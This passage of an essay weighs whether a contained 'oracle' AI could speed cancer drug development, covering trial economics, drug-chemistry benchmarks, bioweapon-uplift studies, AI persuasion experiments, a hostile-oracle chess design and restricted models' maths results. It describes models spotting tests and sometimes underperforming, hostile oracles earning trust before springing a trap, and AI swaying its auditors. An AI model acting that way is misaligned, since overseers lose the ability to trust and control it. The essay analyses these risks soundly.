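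Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* to a later interview in which Amodei suggested that trials might eventually take one year. She says he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better molecule raises the chance of success, but doctors still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the disease to take its course.

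Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, especially in older women. Researchers can test drugs for it on rats whose bones respond much like human bones, and 83.7 per cent of its phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 57.8 per cent for all diseases. Yet trials are still slow and expensive despite these good predictions, and only two drugs are in late-stage trials. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so each phase 3 trial follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

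A drug that prevented nearly all fractures would need a smaller trial than one that prevented a third of them, so osteoporosis does not refute the calculation about deaths. But it shows that the savings are modest when the event that matters is rare. Pancreatic cancer is one of the most favourable cases for Amodei because events come very soon, while preventing cancer in healthy people is one of the least favourable, since doctors might have to wait decades to see who falls ill.

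Trials can finish sooner if regulators accept an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour or a change in the blood, instead of survival. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found the FDA accepted such signs in about 92 per cent of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Private companies invested 112 per cent more in blood cancers. An oracle could suggest which early signs to use, but people would have to confirm that they predict survival. Getting bone density accepted as such a sign in osteoporosis took 12 years, mostly because companies held the trial data separately, nobody had much reason to pay for the work, and the official process was slow and unclear.

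Teslo and Transformer both also point out a circular problem. To predict how drugs behave in people, an AI needs data from people, and these come mainly from trials that run at today's speed. Teslo therefore wants more small early trials designed for learning, and points to Australia, where an ethics committee's approval is usually enough to start one. Amodei wants regulators to require less when a treatment clearly works. Either reform would help the facility, but its oracle couldn't bring them about by answering questions about molecules.

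### Eight years instead of twelve

Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, told the Financial Times in November 2026 that AI would not cure cancer in five or ten years. His main reason is that scientists understand only about 5 per cent of what happens in the human body. They understand a much larger share of computer programming, so AI can learn far more about programming. He expects a decade of AI to cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to eight, and hopes it will raise the success rate of drugs entering human trials from 8 to 12 per cent.

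Narasimhan has interests on both sides. He sits on the board of Amodei's company, Anthropic, which might incline him to talk up AI. He also runs a large drug company, whose business depends on few others being able to develop drugs. He says the truth probably lies "somewhere in the middle" between the AI companies' forecasts and the drug industry's scepticism.

Narasimhan's forecast of eight years happens to match a simple calculation for the facility. If an oracle named the right target and molecule on its first day, and the laboratory and animal tests took no time, the first four of the 12 years would disappear and eight would remain. But Narasimhan doesn't expect the whole saving to come from those first four years. Flash.gr reports that Novartis thinks AI can take up to two years off the work before human trials, so at least two more would have to come from the trials and the review.

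If the success rate rose from 8 to 12 per cent, companies would test about 8.3 drugs in people for every one approved, down from 12.5. With the same number of drugs entering trials, approvals would rise by half, and the FDA would approve about 75 new drugs a year instead of about 50.

Faster development brings each drug to patients sooner, but it does not raise the number approved each year unless the time and money saved go into testing more drugs. Getting a drug four years sooner makes an enormous difference to patients who are already ill, but the success rate matters more for making several major diseases curable within ten or twenty years.

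Suppose "transforming medicine" required 500 new drugs a year. At a 12 per cent success rate, about 4,200 drugs would have to enter phase 1 every year. Fifty approvals at 8 per cent imply about 625 now. At a 90 per cent success rate, 560 would be enough, fewer than enter today. Many more of them would go on to phase 3, though, so hospitals would have to find patients for more than 500 large trials a year where they now need fewer than 100. (These are rough figures, since companies often test one drug for several diseases.)

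An oracle that made almost every trial succeed would therefore come close to what Amodei forecasts, even if each trial took as long as it does now. Narasimhan's 12 per cent is far lower. Raising the phase 1 success rate to the 88 per cent that Jayatunga and colleagues found for AI-discovered molecules, and leaving the other stages unchanged, would give about the same result, 13 per cent. Narasimhan may be too cautious about what a much more capable AI could do. But nobody has yet shown that AI improves the odds in phase 2 or phase 3, and Amodei's forecast depends on a large improvement there.

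Narasimhan allows for a much greater acceleration if regulators become convinced that AI can predict with great confidence how a drug will behave in people, and require fewer trials. He still expects companies to test new drugs on animals and humans, according to Realtid's *Novartis vd*, a Swedish account of the interview. Regulators might be harder to convince if the AI is contained, because they would have to trust predictions from a system that its own operators do not trust. The staff could build up a record by sealing the AI's forecasts before each trial and comparing them with the results, but they would need many trials to show how reliable the forecasts are.

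### Obstacles that a better answer does not remove

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) goes further than Narasimhan and argues that a lack of intelligence is not what holds back cures. By some estimates, she writes, medical knowledge was doubling every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, yet the number of new drugs approved each year hardly rose. When her father was diagnosed with oesophageal cancer, in the years after 2011, about 20 per cent of patients survived for five years, and the figure she found 14 years later was 21.9 per cent.

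Javorsky puts much of the blame on money, because companies have dropped promising drugs that could not earn enough. In *F Cancer*, a response to her essay, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeats her example of tanespimycin, a cancer drug. It was difficult to produce and had little time left on its patent, which made further trials hard to justify. Javorsky also mentions halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI and tested in 2020. Patients still can't get it, which she attributes to the poor profits in antibiotics, since doctors have to use new ones sparingly to prevent resistance.

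The same problem grows as doctors divide cancer into rarer types. *On the Economic Infeasibility of Personalized Medicine* uses an investment model to show that if every targeted drug needs its own trials and approval, companies eventually stop investing as patient groups shrink. If a facility found a separate cure for each of 50 kinds of lung cancer, someone would have to pay for 50 sets of trials.

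Regulators' methods can also hide a drug's benefit. Javorsky says in a summary of her essay that the FDA's framework dates from 1962 and assumes one drug, one disease and one average result. A drug that works remarkably well in 30 per cent of patients may therefore fail. If it halves the death rate in those patients and does nothing for the others, the overall rate falls by roughly 15 per cent, and the formula for deaths shows that a trial needs about 1,200 deaths to detect that. The trial would need only 65 if doctors could tell in advance who would respond and enrolled only those patients.

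A stringent prompt could help a good deal here. The staff could give the oracle past patients' genetic profiles and ask which of ten blood or tissue tests best predicts who will respond. Doctors could check the answer in a new group of patients. The gain would come from better knowledge, which suggests Javorsky separates institutions from intelligence too sharply.

Javorsky's evidence on past progress is also less bleak than she makes it sound. In her summary she calls cancer mortality "largely flat", but the American Cancer Society reports that the US death rate from cancer fell by about a third between 1991 and 2022 because of less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. The number of papers published is a poor measure of available intelligence, since many repeat one another or are wrong. Javorsky herself says up to 70 per cent of biomedical findings fail to replicate.

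Marcus agrees with her about incentives but thinks she underrates the need for better algorithms. He quotes David Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, who says today's models are not particularly good at chemistry and biology because their developers trained them on human language.

Javorsky's institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence, so she has her own reasons to doubt its benefits. But she is enthusiastic about narrower AI trained on good data to predict whether a compound is toxic, design a molecule or spot a tumour on a scan. If she is right that such systems can provide most of the help that intelligence can offer, the facility might need a much less capable AI than its planners imagine, and would have less risk to contain.

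### Answering without a laboratory

Any AI, contained or not, would face every obstacle described so far. Containment adds more difficulties, mainly by separating the AI from the laboratory. A recent benchmark gives some idea of how today's models perform under those conditions.

In November 2026, OpenAI released MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems drawn from 117 papers and patents in medicinal chemistry. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports that the models received the information researchers had at a chosen point in a real project and had one attempt to answer, without tools, feedback or new experiments. The facility's oracle would be in much the same position each time the staff asked it a question.

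GPT-6 Astra earned 95.4 per cent of the available credit for working out molecular structures from drawings and lists of chemical groups. In one problem, it correctly assembled a molecule with an 18-atom ring in all ten attempts, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. But GPT-6 Astra earned only about half the credit for selecting compounds and for predicting their numerical properties. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 84.5 per cent on the benchmark as a whole, compared with 83.3 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

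A problem about drugs that block PRMT5, a protein cancer researchers study, shows why selection is harder. The model had to predict how strongly three related compounds would block the protein in cells, how easily they would cross a cell barrier and how fast liver enzymes would break them down. In the real experiments, one compound blocked PRMT5 at a lower dose, but another crossed the barrier more easily and lasted longer, so a chemist who compared only their strength would have missed the trade-off.

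The benchmark gives partial credit for predictions that come close, so half the credit does not mean that half the answers were right. OpenAI also scored the two kinds of task by different rules, and it cannot rule out that the models had seen some of the published results in training. It says the scores do not show whether a model can discover a drug. Still, a stringent prompt requires choosing the best compound, which was among the tasks a very strong model did worst.

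Scientists normally deal with poor predictions by doing another experiment. The facility can do this too, but more slowly. Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of designing, making and testing, and each takes six weeks. If the committee spends an extra week per round reviewing what goes into and out of the facility, containment adds 20 weeks. That is short compared with 12 years of development, but Transformer puts deaths from cancer at more than 188,000 a week. If the drug would have prevented 1 per cent of them, the delay would lead to about 38,000 more deaths.

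The facility would lose more time if the alternative were an AI that ran its own robotic laboratory. If such a laboratory finished a round in three days, it would complete all 20 in two months, while the facility would take about 2.7 years. This comparison overstates what robots can do now. Jacob Kimmel, who heads the biotechnology company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with biological research because it requires many small decisions and very skilful hands. But Anthropic has been buying small biotechnology companies and setting up its own laboratories, so at least one AI developer expects close contact with experiments to be worth paying for.

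*Machines of Loving Grace* also assumes such contact. Amodei imagines an AI that does all of a biologist's work, including directing experiments by controlling robots or by telling people what to do, as a professor does with students. An oracle could give some of the same instructions through its staff, but the staff would have to take time to review each one or give up much of the protection.

Containment may also make the AI's answers worse. An oracle limited to a fixed list of answers could not have invented rentosertib. Any contained AI learns only what the staff write down and bring in. A chemist may not record that a sample has turned cloudy, but an AI with cameras in the laboratory might see it. However, hospitals might be more willing to give detailed patient records to a computer with no outside connection than to a public AI service.

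None of these drawbacks need slow down the trials. An AI outside the facility could match patients to trials, draft applications and suggest which hospitals should take part, but Teslo thinks this would help only slightly. Ordinary software could also do these tasks without the oracle. On Novartis's averages, a drug would spend about eight years in trials and review whether it came from the facility or from an AI with its own laboratory.

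## Experiments on harmful uses and persuasive effects of AI answers

An AI that gets better at finding drugs also gets better at finding poisons, because drug designers need to know which molecules to avoid. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug company, demonstrated this after the organisers of a Swiss arms control conference asked it to speak about how people might misuse AI for drug discovery. The company's scientists later wrote that they had never thought about this before. To prepare, Fabio Urbina and his colleagues changed a piece of their design software to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours it had generated 40,000 of them, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They included a known nerve agent and new molecules that appeared even more toxic.

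Nobody made any of the molecules, and the toxicity of the new ones is only predicted. The exercise also had no comparison group, so it does not measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI's help than without it. It is better evidence of how similar the harmful use is to drug discovery. Urbina says in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

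The cancer facility's staff could do much the same without changing any software. The prompt "Which of these 1,000 molecules is the most poisonous?" restricts the answer as tightly as the one about binding, so the format doesn't protect against the person who writes the question. Urbina and his co-authors recommended that companies keep such models behind an interface to control how others use them, and that there be a hotline for reporting anyone who developed toxic molecules for purposes other than treatment. Only the hotline would help against a company's own staff.

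### Beginners in a real laboratory

Carrying out a harmful design in biology takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners acquire that skill. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the developers' safety filters.

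For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone and without instructions in an equipped laboratory for four hours a day. Their five tasks included measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing cells and producing a harmless virus. Together, the tasks simulated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

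Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that about 19 per cent would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

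The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a reduction of about a quarter in the success rate to more than a doubling. For the core tasks as a whole, the estimate was 1.32, with a similarly wide interval.

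Other measures tended to favour the AI group. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

The trial makes a very large uplift unlikely for beginners using the models of mid-2025. It is weak evidence about later models, which are far more capable and whose users have had longer to learn how to question them. Experts may also gain more than beginners, because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. But the participants did not have to do some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining the materials and linking the steps together, so even those who succeeded might have failed outside the trial.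 Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

Unlike the beginners in this trial, the facility's staff would be experts with a much stronger AI. The trial is more relevant to an outsider who reads one of the facility's published answers. That person could have a perfect design and still fail for lack of laboratory skill, just as making the oracle's cures would require skilled chemists.

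### How Anthropic judges its own models

Developers have run trials with experts and newer models, but with far fewer people. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it published a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, that uses two thresholds. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind.

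Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 crosses CB-1, but treats the model as if it does. It judged that Mythos 5 does not cross CB-2, and called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic thinks the model is too weak at producing original ideas and recovering from serious mistakes to replace most of the best specialists, but that it could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts and materially improve their chances of success.

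The trials behind these judgements were small. In one, five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, worked on catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. In another, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet, so one unusually good chemist could have changed the comparison. The chemical tests also suggested that the model helped people more if they already knew more, which fits the idea that results from beginners are a poor guide to how much it helps experts. The biology results are harder to interpret because the tested version, which lacked the usual safeguards, showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the tasks. Anthropic does not think this changed its conclusions much.

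In July, Anthropic made the same two judgements about Claude Opus 5. In September, it again concluded, "with some uncertainty", that its newest model, Mythos 5.1, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The standard may have changed between these assessments, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons since the previous report.

In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside researchers examined the September decision. They agree that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they had only Anthropic's public evidence. They point out that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the tests that relied on human judgement, and that only three assessed help with chemical weapons. They also suspect that the RNA sequence design test underestimated the model, because the human competitors had an estimated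 two to ten times more resources.

The reviewers mainly object that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks. Outside firms had run some of the June tests for the company, but running a test for a developer is different from checking the developer's conclusion. The reviewers cite SecureBio's report on one of Anthropic's risk reports as an example of how an assessor could work with unpublished data. Nobody appears to have published such a check of the judgement about Mythos 5.1.

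Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names three outside organisations that tested the underlying model before its release, including the British government's AI Security Institute, but reports no conclusion about biological weapons. The model's outputs also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of earlier Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. A facility's operators would have the same problem with an oracle that could recognise a test, and outsiders would have little reason to accept the operators' assurances if nobody else could examine the oracle.

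### Limits on who may ask

Anthropic already restricts who may question its best model about biology, so its experience gives some idea of what such limits achieve. Help Net Security reports that the public version, Fable 5.2, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but passes most biology research tasks to an older model. Organisations that want the full abilities can apply to a vetting programme.

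Blocking whole subjects also blocks useful work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic reduced the number of biology blocks by about 85 per cent, because the filters were stopping too many harmless requests. It kept blocking dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology. The cancer facility could not work under that rule, because its researchers would need to ask toxicology questions, such as whether a drug will damage the heart. Its operators would instead have to restrict who can use the AI, and let those people ask about almost anything.

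Limiting access to selected people greatly reduces the risk from outsiders. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would use an AI to cause mass harm if they could. A public service with 100 million users would have 10,000 such people, while the chance that a staff of 50 would include even one is about one in 200. Vetting should lower that chance further, although a hostile government might try to recruit someone inside. The model itself may also leave the facility. In June, Anthropic thought a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model.

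The remaining risk comes from people with training and access. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Insiders may also work under weaker safeguards than the public does. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes one such gap, which lasted 11 months. The 133 million figure counts unfiltered exchanges, not attempts at misuse. At the facility, a rule about who may ask questions would not stop the operators themselves if they agreed to ask a harmful one.

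Such rules also don't apply to an answer that is already public. A patent or paper describes a new drug to everyone, and regulators and doctors need to know what patients are being given. If the oracle found a cheap way to make a class of molecules, any skilled reader could use the method on molecules that the staff would never have asked about. The operators would have to examine each answer before publishing it. That may take experts from several other fields, as biologists discovered when they reconsidered mirror bacteria.

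### AI against champion debaters

An AI can also influence well-meaning people who are allowed to question it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which involved nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. They first released the results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

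In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a partner who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI. To isolate the effect of persuasion, the researchers compared these participants with people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

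| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points in that experiment, and did slightly better than its overall average. No individual's estimated effect was as large as the AI's.

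The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the same length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims moved people about as much as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to feel that a partner had lied when more of the claims were false.

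In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the influence wore off. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

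These results support part of Sam Altman's forecast that superhuman persuasion would arrive before superhuman general intelligence, at least for short text conversations between strangers. A committee deciding whether to skip animal tests would be harder to persuade, because its members would know more than survey participants, have more at stake and expect the AI to be untrustworthy. But knowledge gave only modest protection in the experiments. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about a policy and 5.4 among those who knew more. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade. Nobody would give an oracle that instruction, but a misaligned one might try to persuade people anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that such an AI could sway its auditors.

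An oracle that returns only a number avoids most of this danger. If the committee also needs an explanation, the experiments suggest keeping it short and slow. Even under those limits, however, an AI persuaded people about as well as a coached champion did. A short explanation also gives the staff fewer claims to check. One group of staff could check the explanation while another decides from the laboratory results without reading it.

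Waiting before an irreversible decision might also help, since the effects faded. But if the drug worked, a delay of several months would lead to preventable deaths. The experiments also do not show what happens when people talk to the same AI every day, as the facility's staff would.

### Advice from an oracle that may be hostile

The people in the persuasion experiments had no reason to think that their partner wanted to harm them, whereas the facility's staff would have to act on advice from an AI that might. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes studying this situation through chess, because machines already play it far better than people.

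In their design, a player faces an opponent of about equal strength and receives advice before every move from a much stronger oracle. A random draw decides whether the oracle is friendly and tries to help the player win, or hostile and tries to make the player lose. The player knows the odds but not the result. The player chooses a move, sees the oracle's suggestion, and then keeps the move or switches, which shows whether the advice has any influence. AI players would first learn the game over millions of rounds, and people could then take the player's place.

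The experiment would show how high the chance of an oracle being friendly must be before players benefit from listening to it. If players did best by ignoring every oracle with less than a 40 per cent chance of being friendly, that would be a worse result for anyone hoping to use a powerful oracle than a cut-off of 20 per cent. Miller and colleagues would also vary the length of the messages, let players ask questions, and have a friendly and a hostile oracle debate each other. The paper reports no results, but it analyses some simpler games that apply quite directly to the facility.

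In one of these, a prize lies behind one of N doors and only the oracle knows which. The player should follow its advice whenever the chance that it is friendly is greater than 1/N, the chance of finding the prize by guessing. By that rule, a facility with 1,000 molecules and time to test only one should follow the advice of even an oracle that is 99 per cent likely to be hostile, because a bad suggestion would waste only that test.

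The sum is different if a bad suggestion can do damage. Suppose that good advice brings a benefit B, bad advice does harm H, and the staff get neither if they ignore the oracle. If p is the probability that the oracle is friendly, acting on its advice pays on average only when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

If the harm would equal the benefit, p has to be above 50 per cent, and if the harm would be 99 times the benefit, p has to be above 99 per cent. The same oracle may therefore be worth consulting about which molecule to measure next, but not about whether to release a new organism.

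A good record does not always justify more trust. In another game, the player opens two doors in turn, and the oracle gives advice before each choice. One door hides a great prize and another a small one. A friendly oracle will point to the great prize first, so finding the small prize first suggests that the oracle is hostile, even though its advice won something. A player who finds the great prize first can safely follow the second suggestion, because a hostile oracle would never have revealed the great prize.

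Miller and colleagues then add a trap that works only if the player opens it second and that takes away far more than the great prize is worth. A hostile oracle now has good reason to lead the player to the great prize first. If the prize is worth 100 and the trap takes away 1,000, a player who follows both suggestions ends up 900 worse off. Similarly, ten successful cancer drugs would be good evidence that the staff could trust their oracle with an eleventh, but much weaker evidence that they could trust it with a factory design that could do more harm than the ten drugs had done good.

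Suspicion makes a friendly oracle less useful. The best chess moves sometimes look strange to people, so a friendly oracle may have to suggest a weaker move that the player will accept. A friendly oracle at the facility might likewise not propose the best molecule because it expects a cautious committee to reject it.

Training hostile oracles could be dangerous. Miller and colleagues suggest extending the experiment to simulated engineering, where a hostile oracle would try to slip a hidden flaw into the player's bridge design, but they warn that someone might later mistake the flawed plans for sound ones. In biology, such an oracle would in effect be searching for weapons that looked beneficial, so they propose deleting its strategies in some cases before anyone sees them. They also accept that the games would not prepare people for an AI that could make its controllers act against their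 own interests. They worry that developers who learned to outwit a chess oracle might believe they could safely handle a far more general one.

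## Cases in which restricted AI systems delivered results to the outside world

Nobody has yet put an oracle in a sealed facility. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic published several scientific results from AI models that the public could not use. These models were restricted systems, meaning AIs that outsiders can use only in part or not at all, while the developer releases some of their results. Like the chemists who would receive a number from the cancer facility, the people who received these results could not question the AI about them.

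But the developers restricted who could use the models, which is different from containing the models. Their own staff could ask open-ended questions, and in two of the cases the AI worked as a large group of agents. The companies also decided which results to publish, and both had reason to choose impressive ones because they were preparing to sell shares to the public. The cases are therefore better evidence about whether outsiders can check and use an AI's answers than about whether containment works.

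### 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had neither released nor named. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems during an internal evaluation and published the results it considered significant enough. The manuscripts form 372 "result families", each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. If each family settled one problem, they would account for about 9 per cent of the problems.

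The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results came from a single fixed procedure, which used about as much computing power per result as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The procedure is fairly close to how an oracle would work, since it takes in a problem and returns a paper. But OpenAI departed from it for some of the most striking claims, including one about the Riemann zeta function, and did not publish the prompts. Other claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

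OpenAI had released such results before, but far fewer of them. Its paper *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten and mentions an earlier one from May, when an unreleased model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.

Many of the October proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. But a company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three papers. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving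 problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 papers are about 2.4 per cent of the 722, but OpenAI's own audit found them in a single day, so the true share of faulty papers may be much higher.

Some of the papers are also very hard to read. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found the paper so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. The writer also asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results, and it replied that the result was "a serious hallucination". That is weak evidence against the proof, because the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, may not have been able to follow it either.

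OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the results. The group said that the collection included solutions to "hundreds" of open questions but did not endorse the findings. The Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and objected that people could begin checking only after a huge number of machine-written texts had appeared. If half of the 722 papers needed a human referee and each took an expert two weeks, the work would take one person about 14 years. A guarded facility could create a similar backlog if it released answers faster than people could check them.

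### The Navier–Stokes claim

A month before the October release, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Port reports in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, while a few mathematicians coordinated the process without shaping the mathematics. If every agent worked the whole time, their combined working time was about a century. OpenAI says it spent another 17 hours formalising and verifying the solution.

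This was much less like an oracle than the October procedure, and much more expensive. Port reports an estimated cost of at least $10 million, and Information Age mentions an allegation of about $15 million from the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. They had also been working on the problem, and accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas. OpenAI denies this.

The dispute affects who deserves credit but not whether the proof is right. OpenAI has said that it will not claim the prize. UA.News' *Інститут Клея не вирішив, чи дати $1 млн за розв’язання гіпотези Рімана*, a Ukrainian account of a BBC report, says that people have not yet verified the solution as confidently as they have the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem.

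### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The function equals zero at infinitely many points. The hypothesis is that all of these points, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions, are complex numbers with real part 1/2.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. UA.News reports that he used an unreleased version. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he had worked on the problem in earnest since 6 October, and the breakthrough came on 15 November. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code.

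Outsiders confirmed the proof quickly. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof as correct on 21 November. By then, dozens of people had recompiled the code without finding an error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran all 175,187 files through several separately developed checkers, one of which took just under 28 minutes and another just over three minutes. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and also found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

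The certified results include a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not broader versions. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize. HeadTopics reports that the institute has moved the problem from its "unsolved" list to its "active" one. Under the institute's rules, a solution must be published, at least two more years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it.

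The proof also bears on two of OpenAI's October manuscripts. One claims that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, and the other makes the weaker claim that it has none above 11/12. According to *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026), Alexander Dunn, a mathematician whose methods the work had used, believed in late October that the weaker result was correct but was still reviewing it with others. If all the relevant zeros have a real part of 1/2, both of OpenAI's claims are true, though its proofs of them could still be faulty.

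Alpöge did almost the opposite of giving Claude a stringent prompt. He talked with it for about six weeks and steered it towards promising approaches. He was openly delighted by it, and wrote that near the end Claude "flew, and danced, and sparkled". If a member of the cancer facility's committee wrote that about the oracle, the others might reasonably doubt that member's impartiality and ask someone else to judge the next drug. But nobody had to rely on Alpöge's judgement, because strangers could check the code on their own computers.

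Mathematicians still don't understand the proof very well. Alpöge admits that it contains methods he has not mastered. HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* quotes Abhishek Saha, a mathematician in London, as saying that knowing a proof exists is different from understanding it. Saha thinks mathematicians could shorten the proof to fewer than 10,000 pages, or perhaps fewer than 1,000, and build new mathematics on its ideas. The facility's critics expect people to act on answers they cannot follow. In this case, people safely accepted a proof they didn't fully understand because it could be checked mechanically.

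### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean's final check on a proof is done by a small piece of code called the kernel, which starts from a few basic axioms and tests whether every step follows by the rules of logic, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. If the kernel works correctly, a proof that passes establishes the stated theorem from those axioms. The kernel only has to check the steps it receives, not decide what an arbitrary program will do, so Turing's halting result doesn't prevent it from working.

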